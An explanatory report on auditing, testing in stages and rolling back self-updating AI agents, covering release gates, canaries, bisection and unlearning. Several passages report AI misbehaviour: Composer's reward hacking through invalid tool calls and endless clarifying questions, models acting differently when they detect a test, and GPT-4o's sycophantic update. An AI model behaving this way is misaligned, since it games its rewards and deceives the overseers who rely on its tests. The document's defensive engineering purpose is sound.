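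Even a complete trail does not show that a lesson is justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion. A conversation rated five stars caused the refund note, but one happy customer is weak evidence for a general policy.

Weights are much harder to trace. Each training cycle for Composer uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from users' interactions. The operator can record which interactions went into a cycle, but that list won't show which of them produced a particular habit. To narrow it down, the operator would have to retrain without some of the data and compare the results.

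The record should also include the rules for selecting and scoring the training data. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which their model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. A record of only the training examples would have left out the discarded conversations, which explained the problem.

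### Restoring a version or running its update again

An operator who has saved a version's weights can restore it by loading the same bytes. If they saved only the inputs to the update, they must run the update again, and the result may differ.

The inputs used to produce a version may later change. Users delete conversations, and outside services replace their models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a trained model, including the code, training data, training settings, random numbers, software and hardware.

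A second reason is that training uses random numbers to set initial values and shuffle data. Saving the seed, the starting number from which software generates them, is not always enough to reproduce them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that different kinds of chip produce different random sequences from the same seed. In ordinary training systems, changing the number of machines can also change the order of the data.

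Even with the same data and random numbers, rounding can change the result, because computers round after each addition and the total can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time.

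Small differences can grow during training. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) reports that retraining an investment model with the same settings and seed on the same device produced returns, relative to a benchmark, ranging from −83.1% to +306.7%. Returns exaggerate the differences between models, since nearly identical portfolios can perform very differently. But in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that small language models retrained from the same seed agreed barely more than differently seeded ones on which harmful requests they refused. A lost version's safety test results are therefore weak evidence about a recreated version, and the operator has to run the tests again.

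A restored model's output can also vary, because servers process several users' requests together and the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Engineers have largely solved this for operators who control their own servers, and the resulting slowdown has shrunk quickly. Hatta recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 1,000 identical outputs from repeated runs in September 2025, but lost about 61.5% of its throughput. A later implementation cut the loss to about 34%. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues got identical outputs while taking only 4% to 17% more time per token than normal serving.

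The guarantee holds only while the serving settings stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical results by fixing the chip model, the software versions, the number format of the weights, and the number of chips sharing the model, although a few models with compressed weights still varied. An operator who wants identical outputs needs to record the runtime settings in each snapshot at this level of detail.

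Training has also become more repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model trained and served with deterministic calculations, with little loss of speed. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that deterministic versions of one central training calculation used to take 19% to 24% longer, and that its own method brings a whole training step within 0.5% of the usual time. Operators have to turn on deterministic training in advance. In the experiments of *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, it diverged from ordinary training within the first steps, so it can't recreate a version trained without it.

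Most of these methods reproduce a result only on the same kind of machine. Donaghy and colleagues released a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training steps anyone can replay, bit for bit, on different makes of chip. They published the data and a checkpoint every 100 steps. No single ordinary computer could replay the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

Such checks could show that an update came from the data in the log. Hatta proposes requiring a signed log of every change a self-improving system makes to itself, including each checkpoint, each change to its training code and each dataset it creates. However, Hatta accepts that full reproducibility is too expensive for most developers of trillion-parameter models.

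Even perfect replay only lets an operator rerun training on recorded conversations. It can't repeat the conversations themselves, because customers and websites would respond differently to another version. For rollback, the operator should therefore save the finished version rather than count on recreating it.

### Keeping logs without keeping everything about users

The conversations that explain an update may contain addresses, complaints and medical details. Users may ask the shop to delete them, and in many places the law gives them that right. But other laws require operators to keep logs, and deleting an entry would break the hash chain.

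*aiAuthZ* resolves much of this conflict by separating the content from the evidence about it. The system encrypts the content and computes the entry's hash from a digest, which is a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the digest, the time and the decision. The chain still passes its checks, and the system records the erasure in a separate entry. Anthropic's memory service similarly lets an operator remove the content of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. If that version is still in use, the operator must first replace or delete the note.

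A digest can still reveal what an entry contained, because anyone who suspects that it held a particular address can compute the digest of that address and compare. Adding a secret random number to the content before computing the digest prevents this, if the operator erases the number along with the content.

Restoring last month's snapshot of the memory store brings back notes that users have since asked the shop to delete. The operator needs a separate list of deletions to apply after every restore, and the list should identify the deleted notes without repeating their contents. Old checkpoints may also reflect deleted conversations, whose influence on the weights can't be removed by deleting a line.

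Deletion also limits what an auditor can verify. Once the shop erases a conversation used for training, nobody can rerun that update exactly, even on fully deterministic machines. The auditor can still see from the log that the conversation existed and which update used it, but can't check whether it explains the change.

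## How can an update be tested and released in stages?

Saved versions let an operator restore an earlier agent, but it is better to stop a bad update before it reaches every customer. A self-updating agent may update several times a day, and the operator has to test each update and release it gradually.

Lonkar describes a procedure for testing and releasing updates in stages, called Evidence-Governed Evolution. Each update passes through four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. Lonkar has tried the procedure only in a simulation, but the paper is unusually exact about the evidence each step needs.

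### From candidate to committed version

Suppose the shop's software proposes version 8 of the agent, with a month of new notes and revised instructions about late parcels.

Version 8 starts as a candidate. The operator freezes it by saving a snapshot and allowing no further changes, and only then draws fresh test cases. If someone revises version 8 after seeing the results, the revised version needs new cases because it may fit the old ones too closely.

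The candidate becomes audit-passed if it meets these conditions, which the operator must fix before seeing any results:

- It does better than the incumbent on at least one main goal, by enough to matter in practice.
- On every protected ability, it does at most slightly worse than a reference version that stays the same from one update to the next.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as a limit on which tools it may use. A high score elsewhere can't make up for a failure here.

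The shop might choose customer ratings as its main goal and protect the share of refunds that comply with its policy. The refund habit would then fail the audit even though it raises ratings. The audit catches this only if somebody thought of refunds beforehand. Averages can also hide rare disasters, so Lonkar recommends hard limits for those. If the results are too uncertain to decide, the current version stays in use, and the log should record the test as inconclusive so that nobody later mistakes the update for a proven failure.

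In the canary state, version 8 does a limited amount of real work. The operator can limit its share of customers, the tools it can use, the number of actions it can take and the data it can see. For example, it might serve 5% of customers and need approval for every refund. The operator also decides in advance what will end the trial and who can end it. If version 8 passes, it becomes the committed version. If it fails, the operator restores the incumbent and tries to repair any harm version 8 caused during the trial.

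### Why the candidate can't learn during its trial

An agent with a memory would normally keep writing to it during the canary. Lonkar rules this out because the agent would soon differ from the one that passed the audit. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, an agent's safety collapsed soon after a single well-rated refund. If that happened in the second week of a canary, the first week's good results would no longer describe the running agent. The operator also couldn't tell whether version 8 or a later memory note had caused the problem.

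The shop could let the agent write new notes to a separate store that it doesn't read until the trial ends. Those notes can go into the next candidate. But during the two-week trial, the agent won't remember what customers told it the day before. Lonkar's alternative is to treat every changed version as a new candidate, which is safe but means restarting the trial after each note.

Some researchers think this gives up too much. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward) in deployed systems, argues that an agent should never stop learning from feedback, and that engineers should treat checkpoints as evolving rather than versioned. Its example is Cursor Tab, a code-completion model with update cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The paper recommends live monitoring of performance and safety, but monitoring is much less useful if the operator can't compare two fixed versions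 or return to one of them. Short release cycles give up little learning, and engineers can still number each version of a model that changes every two hours.

### How much better a candidate has to be

A candidate can do well in a test by luck. The evaluator, often another AI model, can also score it too highly, for example because of a bias toward the candidate's style. Lonkar's acceptance rule accounts for both.

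Each test case gets a score between 0 and 1. Let d̄ be the candidate's average lead over the version it is compared with, across n fresh cases. Let w̄ be the amount by which the evaluator exaggerates that lead. The operator estimates w̄ from m other cases, which a more trustworthy procedure also scores, such as human judges who don't know which version they are judging. A cautious estimate of the true lead is then

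L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

The square-root terms allow for chance error and shrink as the number of cases grows. The operator accepts error probabilities e and c in measuring d̄ and w̄. The candidate passes if L ≥ δ for at least one main goal, where δ is the smallest improvement worth having, and L ≥ −ε for every protected ability, where ε is the largest tolerable loss.

Suppose version 8 leads by 0.15 on the shop's main goal, the evaluator exaggerates by 0.02, and δ is 0.05. With 20,000 cases of each kind and e and c at about 0.005, the margins are 0.023 and 0.046:

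L = 0.15 − 0.023 − 0.02 − 0.046 = 0.061

Version 8 passes this part of the audit. With 5,000 cases of each kind, both margins would double and L would fall to −0.008, so the same measured lead would be inconclusive.

Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten candidates, about half of them harmful, under nine combinations of evaluator bias and sample size. The full rule never accepted a harmful candidate. When the evaluator exaggerated by 0.25, a rule without the correction for w̄ accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. The full rule accepted only 52.6% to 76.2% of the good candidates when it had 5,000 cases, but all of them when it had 20,000.

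The correction can fail when the cases used to measure the evaluator's bias don't represent the real test. In another run, the evaluator exaggerated by 0.25 on the real test but by only 0.05 on those cases, and the rule accepted a harmful candidate in every series. The rule also needs many cases. In Lonkar's planning example, the first candidate needs 84,564 cases for each measure, and the more trustworthy procedure has to score 67,651 of them. Few operators could pay human judges to do that for every update. These are worst-case figures, and methods that account for how much the scores actually vary can need fewer cases.

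### Testing both versions on the same problems

Test cases vary in difficulty, which can hide a small difference in performance between two versions. In a paired test, both versions answer the same cases, so the effect of difficulty mostly cancels out.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* relies on such tests. In this November 2026 study, a 27-billion-parameter model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could change its own weights by writing code. The researchers blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change itself. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to compare an edit with the original weights.

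For each of m problems, both versions give n answers, using the same random seeds. Let dᵢ be the share of correct answers to problem i with the edit, minus the share without it. The estimated effect and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, are

δ̂ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − δ̂)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose the original and edited models each try four problems eight times. The original gets 4, 8, 0 and 6 answers right, and the edited model gets 6, 8, 1 and 5. The differences in the fraction correct are 0.25, 0, 0.125 and −0.125. The average gain is 6.25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 8 points, so four problems are too few to tell whether the edit helped. The standard error is calculated from the four differences rather than the individual answers because eight answers to one problem tend to be right or wrong together. For the same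 reason, the shop shouldn't count ten conversations with one customer as ten independent cases.

The researchers ran eight sessions in which the software checked the model's edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. They tested the submitted edits on 490 problems that no session had seen:

| Session | Result of the check | Decision | Change on the 490 problems |
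|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 points | Submitted | +0.5 (95% interval −0.9 to +1.9) |
| 2 | +6.6 points | Submitted | +4.0 (+2.3 to +5.7) |
| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit left to check | Withdrew | – |
| 5 and 6 | +0.2 points each | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | +2.5 points | Submitted | +6.6 (+5.0 to +8.1) |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly because fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. All 490 problems were mathematics, so the test could not have revealed a loss of safety.

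The check could screen out useless edits but could not rank the useful ones. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, yet one edit had almost no effect on performance on new problems and the other improved it the most. The check used fewer problems than the final test and cut answers off at a quarter of the length the final test allowed. An operator who shortens a test to save money may be testing the agent under conditions it won't meet in use.

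The final test needs fresh cases. In an earlier session, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on practice problems that the model had also used to find its edit, but by only 1.1 points on the 490 unseen problems.

A smaller related model with 9 billion parameters did much worse, submitting an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could have shown a loss. That session had no check on reserved problems, and the model alone decided what to submit. An outside gate that tested the edit on a few problems the model could already solve would have stopped it.

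The researchers also had the 27B model repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one of the copy's matrices (tables of weights) with random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It found a matrix with a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical one, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. On six image benchmarks that the model had not used in the repair, the copy's score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

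The copy reached 55.0% with only the change to the damaged matrix. The other 19 changes made the repair worse, but the model submitted all 20 together and the package passed its tests. The parts of an update are worth testing separately where possible. If the operator has a clean checkpoint, loading it is better than attempting a repair, since even the best repair here did not quite restore the original.

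### Small losses and lucky passes

The small losses that a gate allows add up quickly when updates are frequent. If each update can score up to 0.5 percentage points below the version it replaces, an agent that updates every five hours could lose 24 points in ten days (48 updates × 0.5 points).

A fixed reference version prevents this. If every candidate must also stay within two points of the version from the start of the year, the total loss can't exceed two points, apart from measurement error. The reference will eventually go out of date, for example when the shop starts selling different products. Lonkar therefore requires a test of the new reference against the old one, and adds any loss allowed there to the total. With a tolerance of two points and a one-point loss allowed at each of three replacements, the agent could end up five points below the original. This limit is valid only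 if the operator keeps using the same measure on the same kind of cases.

Tolerances this small are also hard to check. Session 1 above used 490 problems with eight answers each, and its result was still uncertain by about 1.4 points in either direction. Reducing that to 0.5 points would have taken roughly eight times as many problems.

Chance becomes a bigger problem as the tests multiply. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of passing any harmful update. If 48 harmful candidates come before it, it will pass 2.4 of them on average, and the chance that at least one gets through is

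1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91%

Lonkar deals with this by setting one error budget for the whole series and giving each new candidate a smaller share. With a budget of 5%, the first candidate gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many candidates follow. A rejection or rollback does not reset the count. Because their shares are smaller, later candidates need more evidence. The hundredth in Lonkar's planning example needs 231,929 cases for each measure, nearly three times as many as the first.

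The same thing happens when an operator repeatedly checks one test and stops as soon as the result is good. To limit this, the operator can plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each. In session 8 of the self-rewriting study, the researchers allowed themselves two checks and lowered the significance threshold for each from 5% to 2.94%. The edit passed at the first check.

### What a canary can detect

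Prepared tests leave out much of what real users do. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI that processes business documents, notes that a fix can look strong on a curated test set and then fail on unusual real documents. The design therefore adds a canary release, which first applies the fix to a share of live work, such as 10%, with automatic rollback.

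A new version and the one it would replace have to run at the same time. Otherwise, a version tested in December may look worse than November's only because parcels arrive late before Christmas. *CARE* (2026) reports on a self-improving customer-service model that shared live traffic in seven regions with the model it was meant to replace, GPT-5.4. The main measure was the share of ratings with four or five stars. Engineers also changed the harness between versions, so a version's score could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its weights. Since the agent can issue refunds and compensation, a version that granted these too readily might also look like an improvement.

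A canary is good at revealing common failures and bad at revealing rare ones. Suppose the incumbent takes a seriously wrong action in 0.1% of conversations and the candidate in 0.2%. For a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula gives the number of conversations that each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

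This assumes that the two versions get equal shares. If the candidate gets only 5%, the incumbent has far more conversations than it needs and the candidate needs about 16,000, so the shop has to handle about 320,000 in total. At 10,000 a day, that takes about a month, and the agent may have proposed hundreds of updates by then. The operator can make updates rarer and larger, accept that small increases in rare harm will go unnoticed, or limit what the agent can do. For refunds, a cap enforced by ordinary code takes less work than any of these tests.

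When even a few bad actions would be too many, the operator can first run the candidate in shadow mode, where it receives the same requests as the current version but its actions have no effect. A mistaken refund, for example, would never be issued, but the operator also wouldn't learn how customers would have responded to the candidate's actions.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has put a fast version of this process into commercial use. Jackson and colleagues describe how it works for the coding model Composer:

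1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor's systems turn those responses into rewards.
3. The training software adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests for significant regressions. These include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the company's benchmark of real-world software engineering.
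5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The full cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps training because the rewards are based on the behaviour of the model being trained, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues expect a higher risk with older data that the model will push some behaviour past the point where it helps users.

The post also reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in users' code more often (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%), and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no group sizes or margins of error. Its measures of satisfaction are also close to the signals the training rewards, so they are weak evidence about anything users don't notice, such as a security flaw in code that otherwise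 works.

Besides making invalid tool calls to escape penalties, Composer learned a second form of reward hacking. It asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to ever stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor's engineers noticed this in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

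Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users complain when a model doesn't do its work, whereas a simulated test would record a higher score. This is convincing when the users are programmers, who want working code and can see when they haven't got it. It is less convincing for the online shop, where a customer who receives an unwarranted refund has no reason to complain and the owner never sees the conversation.

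The regression tests have gaps too. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor says that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style or effort on a task well, although both matter to users. They are similarly poor at catching a habit of asking too many questions. Feedback may also slow down. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and hear from users only every few hours. A canary would then need more time to collect the same number of results.

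### Gates for rules, code and robot skills

Changes outside the weights are easier to test one at a time. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules that an agent writes for itself, *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) for the agent's source code, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) for the skills of a simulated robot arm.

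| System | Tests before release | Safeguards afterwards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebati and colleagues | Repeat up to five past sessions with the new rule | Repeat stored cases with all the rules together | 211 of 383 rules rejected after replay fixed one problem but caused another |
| Cai and colleagues | Repeat failed tasks in isolated copies of the agent | Health checks and automatic rollback | Average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on four tasks |
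| Qin and colleagues | Compatibility checks, simulation, shadow mode | Monitoring and rollback | Unsafe activations fell from 60% to 0% in the last round |

In the Self-Healing Harness, an agent that fails at something writes a rule to avoid repeating the failure. Software that the agent can't edit then tests the rule by repeating up to three failed sessions and up to two in which something went well. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no score may fall by 0.05 or more in any session. Checking only the original problem would have meant accepting all 211 rules that fixed it but broke something else. The true number of such rules is probably higher, because the software checked at most two successful sessions for each rule.

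Agents completed more of their work with the harness than without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that kept all its rules, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the gate. Running agents with the harness cost 1.72 times as much and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

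GPT-5.6 Luna, working on tasks in simulated apps, got worse even though each of its rules had passed testing. It started slightly ahead of the same model without the harness and ended slightly behind, while its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or competed for the model's attention. Tayebati and colleagues tested the rules together only on stored failures, but the decline consisted of small losses across many other tasks. Periodic comparison with an agent that has no learned rules would have revealed the decline.

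MOSS deals with faults that new instructions can't fix because they lie in the program around the model. A coding tool rewrites the program, and MOSS runs isolated copies of the new version on the tasks that failed. If the failures disappear, MOSS asks the user for permission to install the new version. After installing it, MOSS checks every five seconds for 90 seconds whether it is running properly. Unless three checks in a row succeed, MOSS restores the last working version. These checks would detect a crash, but they wouldn't detect that an agent had developed a habit of giving refunds.

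The improvement from 0.25 to 0.61 comes from the same four tasks that MOSS used to find and fix the fault, so it doesn't show that the agent improved at anything else. Cai and colleagues decided against a canary release because each user has a single agent with its own memory and passwords. To run two versions side by side, they would have had to keep each conversation on one version or copy the user's data between versions. An operator with thousands of such agents could update a few users' agents first, as long as those users are reasonably typical.

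Qin and colleagues gave simulated robots new versions of their skills over six rounds and deliberately made some of the versions faulty. Initial checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. Of the problems that the tests found, 40% were missed in simulation and caught in shadow mode. When conditions changed after a release, rollback restored safe operation about 80% of the time.

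Qin and colleagues also estimated what each stage contributes. They found that 6.2% of activated versions would have led to unsafe behaviour without shadow mode, 10.4% without monitoring, and 12.5% without simulation. They calculated these figures from recorded runs rather than repeating the whole experiment each time.

The checks may also have prevented some improvement. Robots that installed every new version succeeded at 72.9% of their tasks, compared with 67.4% for robots with the full set of checks and 65.5% for robots that never changed. By these figures, the checks prevented about three quarters of the improvement, although the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance.

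### An update that passed and had to be withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it. Results from its prepared tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it decided to rely on the positive test results.

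OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the update clearly had a problem. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Engineers planned this update and chose its data, so it wasn't a self-update. But one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI then judged the result by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users was bound to do well when a group of users rated it. An operator who trains an agent on ratings needs at least one test that doesn't depend on them. OpenAI also believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had looked good separately, much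 like the rules that had each passed the Self-Healing Harness.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to feedback from people who test a model by hand. Hand testing is harder for an agent with a new version every five hours, but an operator could still have people test one version a day and hold back further releases until they finish.

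### Models that can tell when they are being tested

All of these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in real use. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is simulated or real and then behave differently. In a simulation, it may try tricks that earn a better reward. This is one engineer's account, but it describes a commercial model rather than an experiment designed to produce the effect.

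A self-updating agent may also learn to tell tests from real use by remembering earlier tests. For example, if it has noted that customers with invented-looking names never come back, it can use that clue to recognize a later test. The operator should therefore discard everything the agent writes during a test. MOSS comes close to this by deleting its isolated copies after each round of testing, but those copies also run without the user's stored conversations and memories. The agent could recognize a test by their absence, and the test would miss any fault that depends on what the agent remembers.

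Tests built from real requests are harder for the agent to recognise as tests. The operator can also compare how often the agent does something, such as offering a refund, in prepared tests and in shadow mode. If the requests are similar but the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the test results are a poor guide to how the agent will behave at work. The agent may also behave differently in shadow mode if it notices that its actions have no effect.

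The canary is the only stage in which the candidate does entirely real work. If a candidate behaves perfectly in tests but does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 real conversations, there is a 95% chance that the failure will occur at least once in about 3,000 canary conversations. A person or other software still has to recognise it when it does.

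## How is a known-good version found and restored?

Some faulty updates will pass every test and the canary. The agent may have gone through dozens more versions by the time the shop's owner notices that refunds have doubled. The owner then has to choose an earlier version, get it working again, and deal with what the faulty versions did.

### Choosing a restore point

The version that was running just before the alarm is often already faulty, because a fault usually begins before anyone notices it.

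An older backup is less likely to contain corruption, but restoring it loses more useful changes. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who mislead an agent into corrupting its own memory, instructions or settings. Backups that the agent had no permission to alter survived these attacks and restored the files in every test. Choosing which backup to restore was harder, and the paper leaves that problem open.

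The longer a fault can go undetected, the longer the operator has to keep old versions. Suppose the shop reviews its refunds once a month. A fault that begins the day after a review can go unnoticed for 30 days, and confirming it may take another week. If the shop deletes versions after 30 days, it will have none left from before the fault. It needs to keep them for at least 37 days, or 14 if it reviews refunds every week.

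A version isn't known-good just because it is old or passed its tests at release. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permissions, to make them more efficient. Some of the new programs saved the result of a permission check and reused it until the user's access token changed. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that someone could withdraw a permission without changing the token. Those programs then kept acting without permission, while the original program, which checked every time, was still correct.

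In 48 runs, the software that managed the rewriting kept an archive of programs with their old test scores. When it chose by those scores, it ended with an unsafe program in 22 runs, although each of those 22 archives contained a correct one. When it ran the current tests on the same archives, it chose a correct program in all 48 runs. Six of those programs still failed on new combinations of events that the tests didn't cover.

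Zhang and colleagues also report 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed repairs failed. Many release procedures, including Lonkar's, keep the current version when a candidate fails. In these cases, that rule always left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original program always restored safety. After another change in the rules, no program in the archive was correct, and the only safe course was to pause until a repair passed. For the shop, pausing would mean sending customers to human staff.

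These were small programs with clear right answers, and a customer-service agent is much harder to judge, but the shop can still ask for similar evidence. A version is a good choice if its files match their recorded hashes, it worked in real use without the fault that raised the alarm, and it passes the current tests, which should include a new one for that fault. The operator should first run the new test on the faulty version, because if that version passes, the test can't show that another version is free of the fault.

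### Searching by halving

An operator with many saved versions doesn't have to test them all. At the five-hour pace that Jackson and colleagues describe, 30 days produce

30 × 24 / 5 = 144 versions

Suppose that the version before these 144 was good, the latest is bad, and the fault appeared once and persisted. The operator tests version 72. If it is bad, the fault began somewhere in versions 1 to 72, and if it is good, in versions 73 to 144. Each further test halves the remaining candidates, rounding up where necessary:

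144 → 72 → 36 → 18 → 9 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 1

The operator finds the first bad version among 144 candidates in at most eight tests. With enough machines, they can save time by running more tests in parallel. Testing 11 evenly spaced versions at once narrows the candidates to 12, and testing 11 of those at once identifies the first bad one. This takes 22 tests but only two rounds.

The operator can restore a clearly safe old version immediately and investigate afterwards when the fault began. They still need that date to work out which customers the faulty versions served.

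Halving fails when an agent declines gradually, because there is no first bad version to find. Suppose the share of refunds that comply with the shop's policy falls evenly from 99% to 92% over the 144 versions. If the operator calls anything below 97% bad, the search ends near version 41, but with a limit of 95% it ends near version 82, more than eight days later. Testing a dozen versions spread over the month would be more useful, since the operator could see the whole decline and decide how far back to go.

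Noisy tests cause a different problem. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that all eight are right is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

One wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half of the versions, and later tests can't correct the mistake. If the operator runs each test three times and takes the majority result, the chance of a fully correct search rises to about 94%, provided the errors are independent, but the search takes up to 24 tests. Rare faults require even more testing. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations needs about 3,000 test conversations per version, so eight steps could take 24,000.

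The fault may also predate the bad behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites studies of harmful memories that have no effect until something activates them much later. If the shop's agent wrote a bad note on day 3 and first retrieved it on day 20, ordinary tests might show the problem starting on day 20, but the version from day 19 would still contain the note. Before restoring a version, the operator should check the log to see where the note came from.

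If every saved version fails, including ones that once worked well, the cause is probably outside the agent, such as a tool that now returns different results. Rolling back the agent will not fix such a problem.

### Putting the weights back

Reloading a saved checkpoint restores the old weights exactly. The operator also has to stop the retraining software. Otherwise the next update may start from the faulty checkpoint, or train the restored model on conversations that the faulty model produced.

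Removing an adapter is just as exact if the operator has kept it separate from the model. Removal is less simple once someone has merged the adapter into the weights or trained a second adapter on top of it. The second adapter was trained to correct a model that included the first, and nobody has tested it without the first. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends checking which adapters and caches are still active after a removal, then testing the whole agent rather than the model alone.

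Subtracting a bad update's changes from the current weights doesn't recover the weights that the later updates would have produced without it, because each update depends on the weights it started from. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0 and every update moves the weight halfway to a target. A bad update with a target of 8 moves the weight to 4, and a good update with a target of 10 then moves it to 7. Subtracting the bad update's change of 4 leaves 3, but the good update alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 5.

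Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining, ideally leaving a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use only the data to be forgotten. The simplest runs training in reverse to make the unwanted answers less likely.

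For simple linear models, Yu and colleagues proved that the result depends on the order of training. They considered two models that learned the same two datasets in opposite orders and then went through the same unlearning. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights beforehand, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and M depends on the forgotten data and the step size. M stretches the difference in the directions that the forgotten data covers. If it adds 10% per step in one direction, the difference there grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 in 20 steps. The ideal result for both models is the same model, one never trained on the data, so the two diverging models can't both end up close to it. A method that ignores training order can't guarantee the right result for both.

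Yu and colleagues found the same dependence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, trained on four datasets in four different orders. After the same unlearning, accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% between orders. The models also tended to forget most slowly what they had learned last, which is inconvenient because operators will often want to remove the latest update. The theorem and experiments don't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, or that prepare for unlearning during training.

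If the later updates are worth keeping, the operator can return to the checkpoint before the bad update and rerun the later ones from there. Rerunning ten updates at Cursor's pace would take about 50 hours. The new candidate needs its own tests, partly because the conversations used in the later updates came from a model that already had the fault. An operator with no clean checkpoint could try to repair the weights directly, as one model did for a copy of itself.

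### Restoring parts that fit together

An old model may not work with new tools or a new memory format. The blog post *The Rollback That Couldn't* (tianpan.co) describes a hypothetical agent that starts inventing refund amounts. The team restores last week's prompt, which refers to a tool that another team has since renamed. Under the old prompt, the agent also treats customer preferences as instructions, because the memory store now holds them in a newer format. The agent gets worse because nobody had tested the old prompt with the current tools and memory.

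The operator therefore has to restore the model, instructions, memory and tools as a set that worked together. Lonkar would add the settings that switch features on and off, the rules for routing requests, and any steps to convert data between formats. Outside services are harder to restore, since the shop can't make its delivery company bring back last month's interface. The shop may have to write a small program that translates the old agent's requests into the new format, and test the agent and program together before release.

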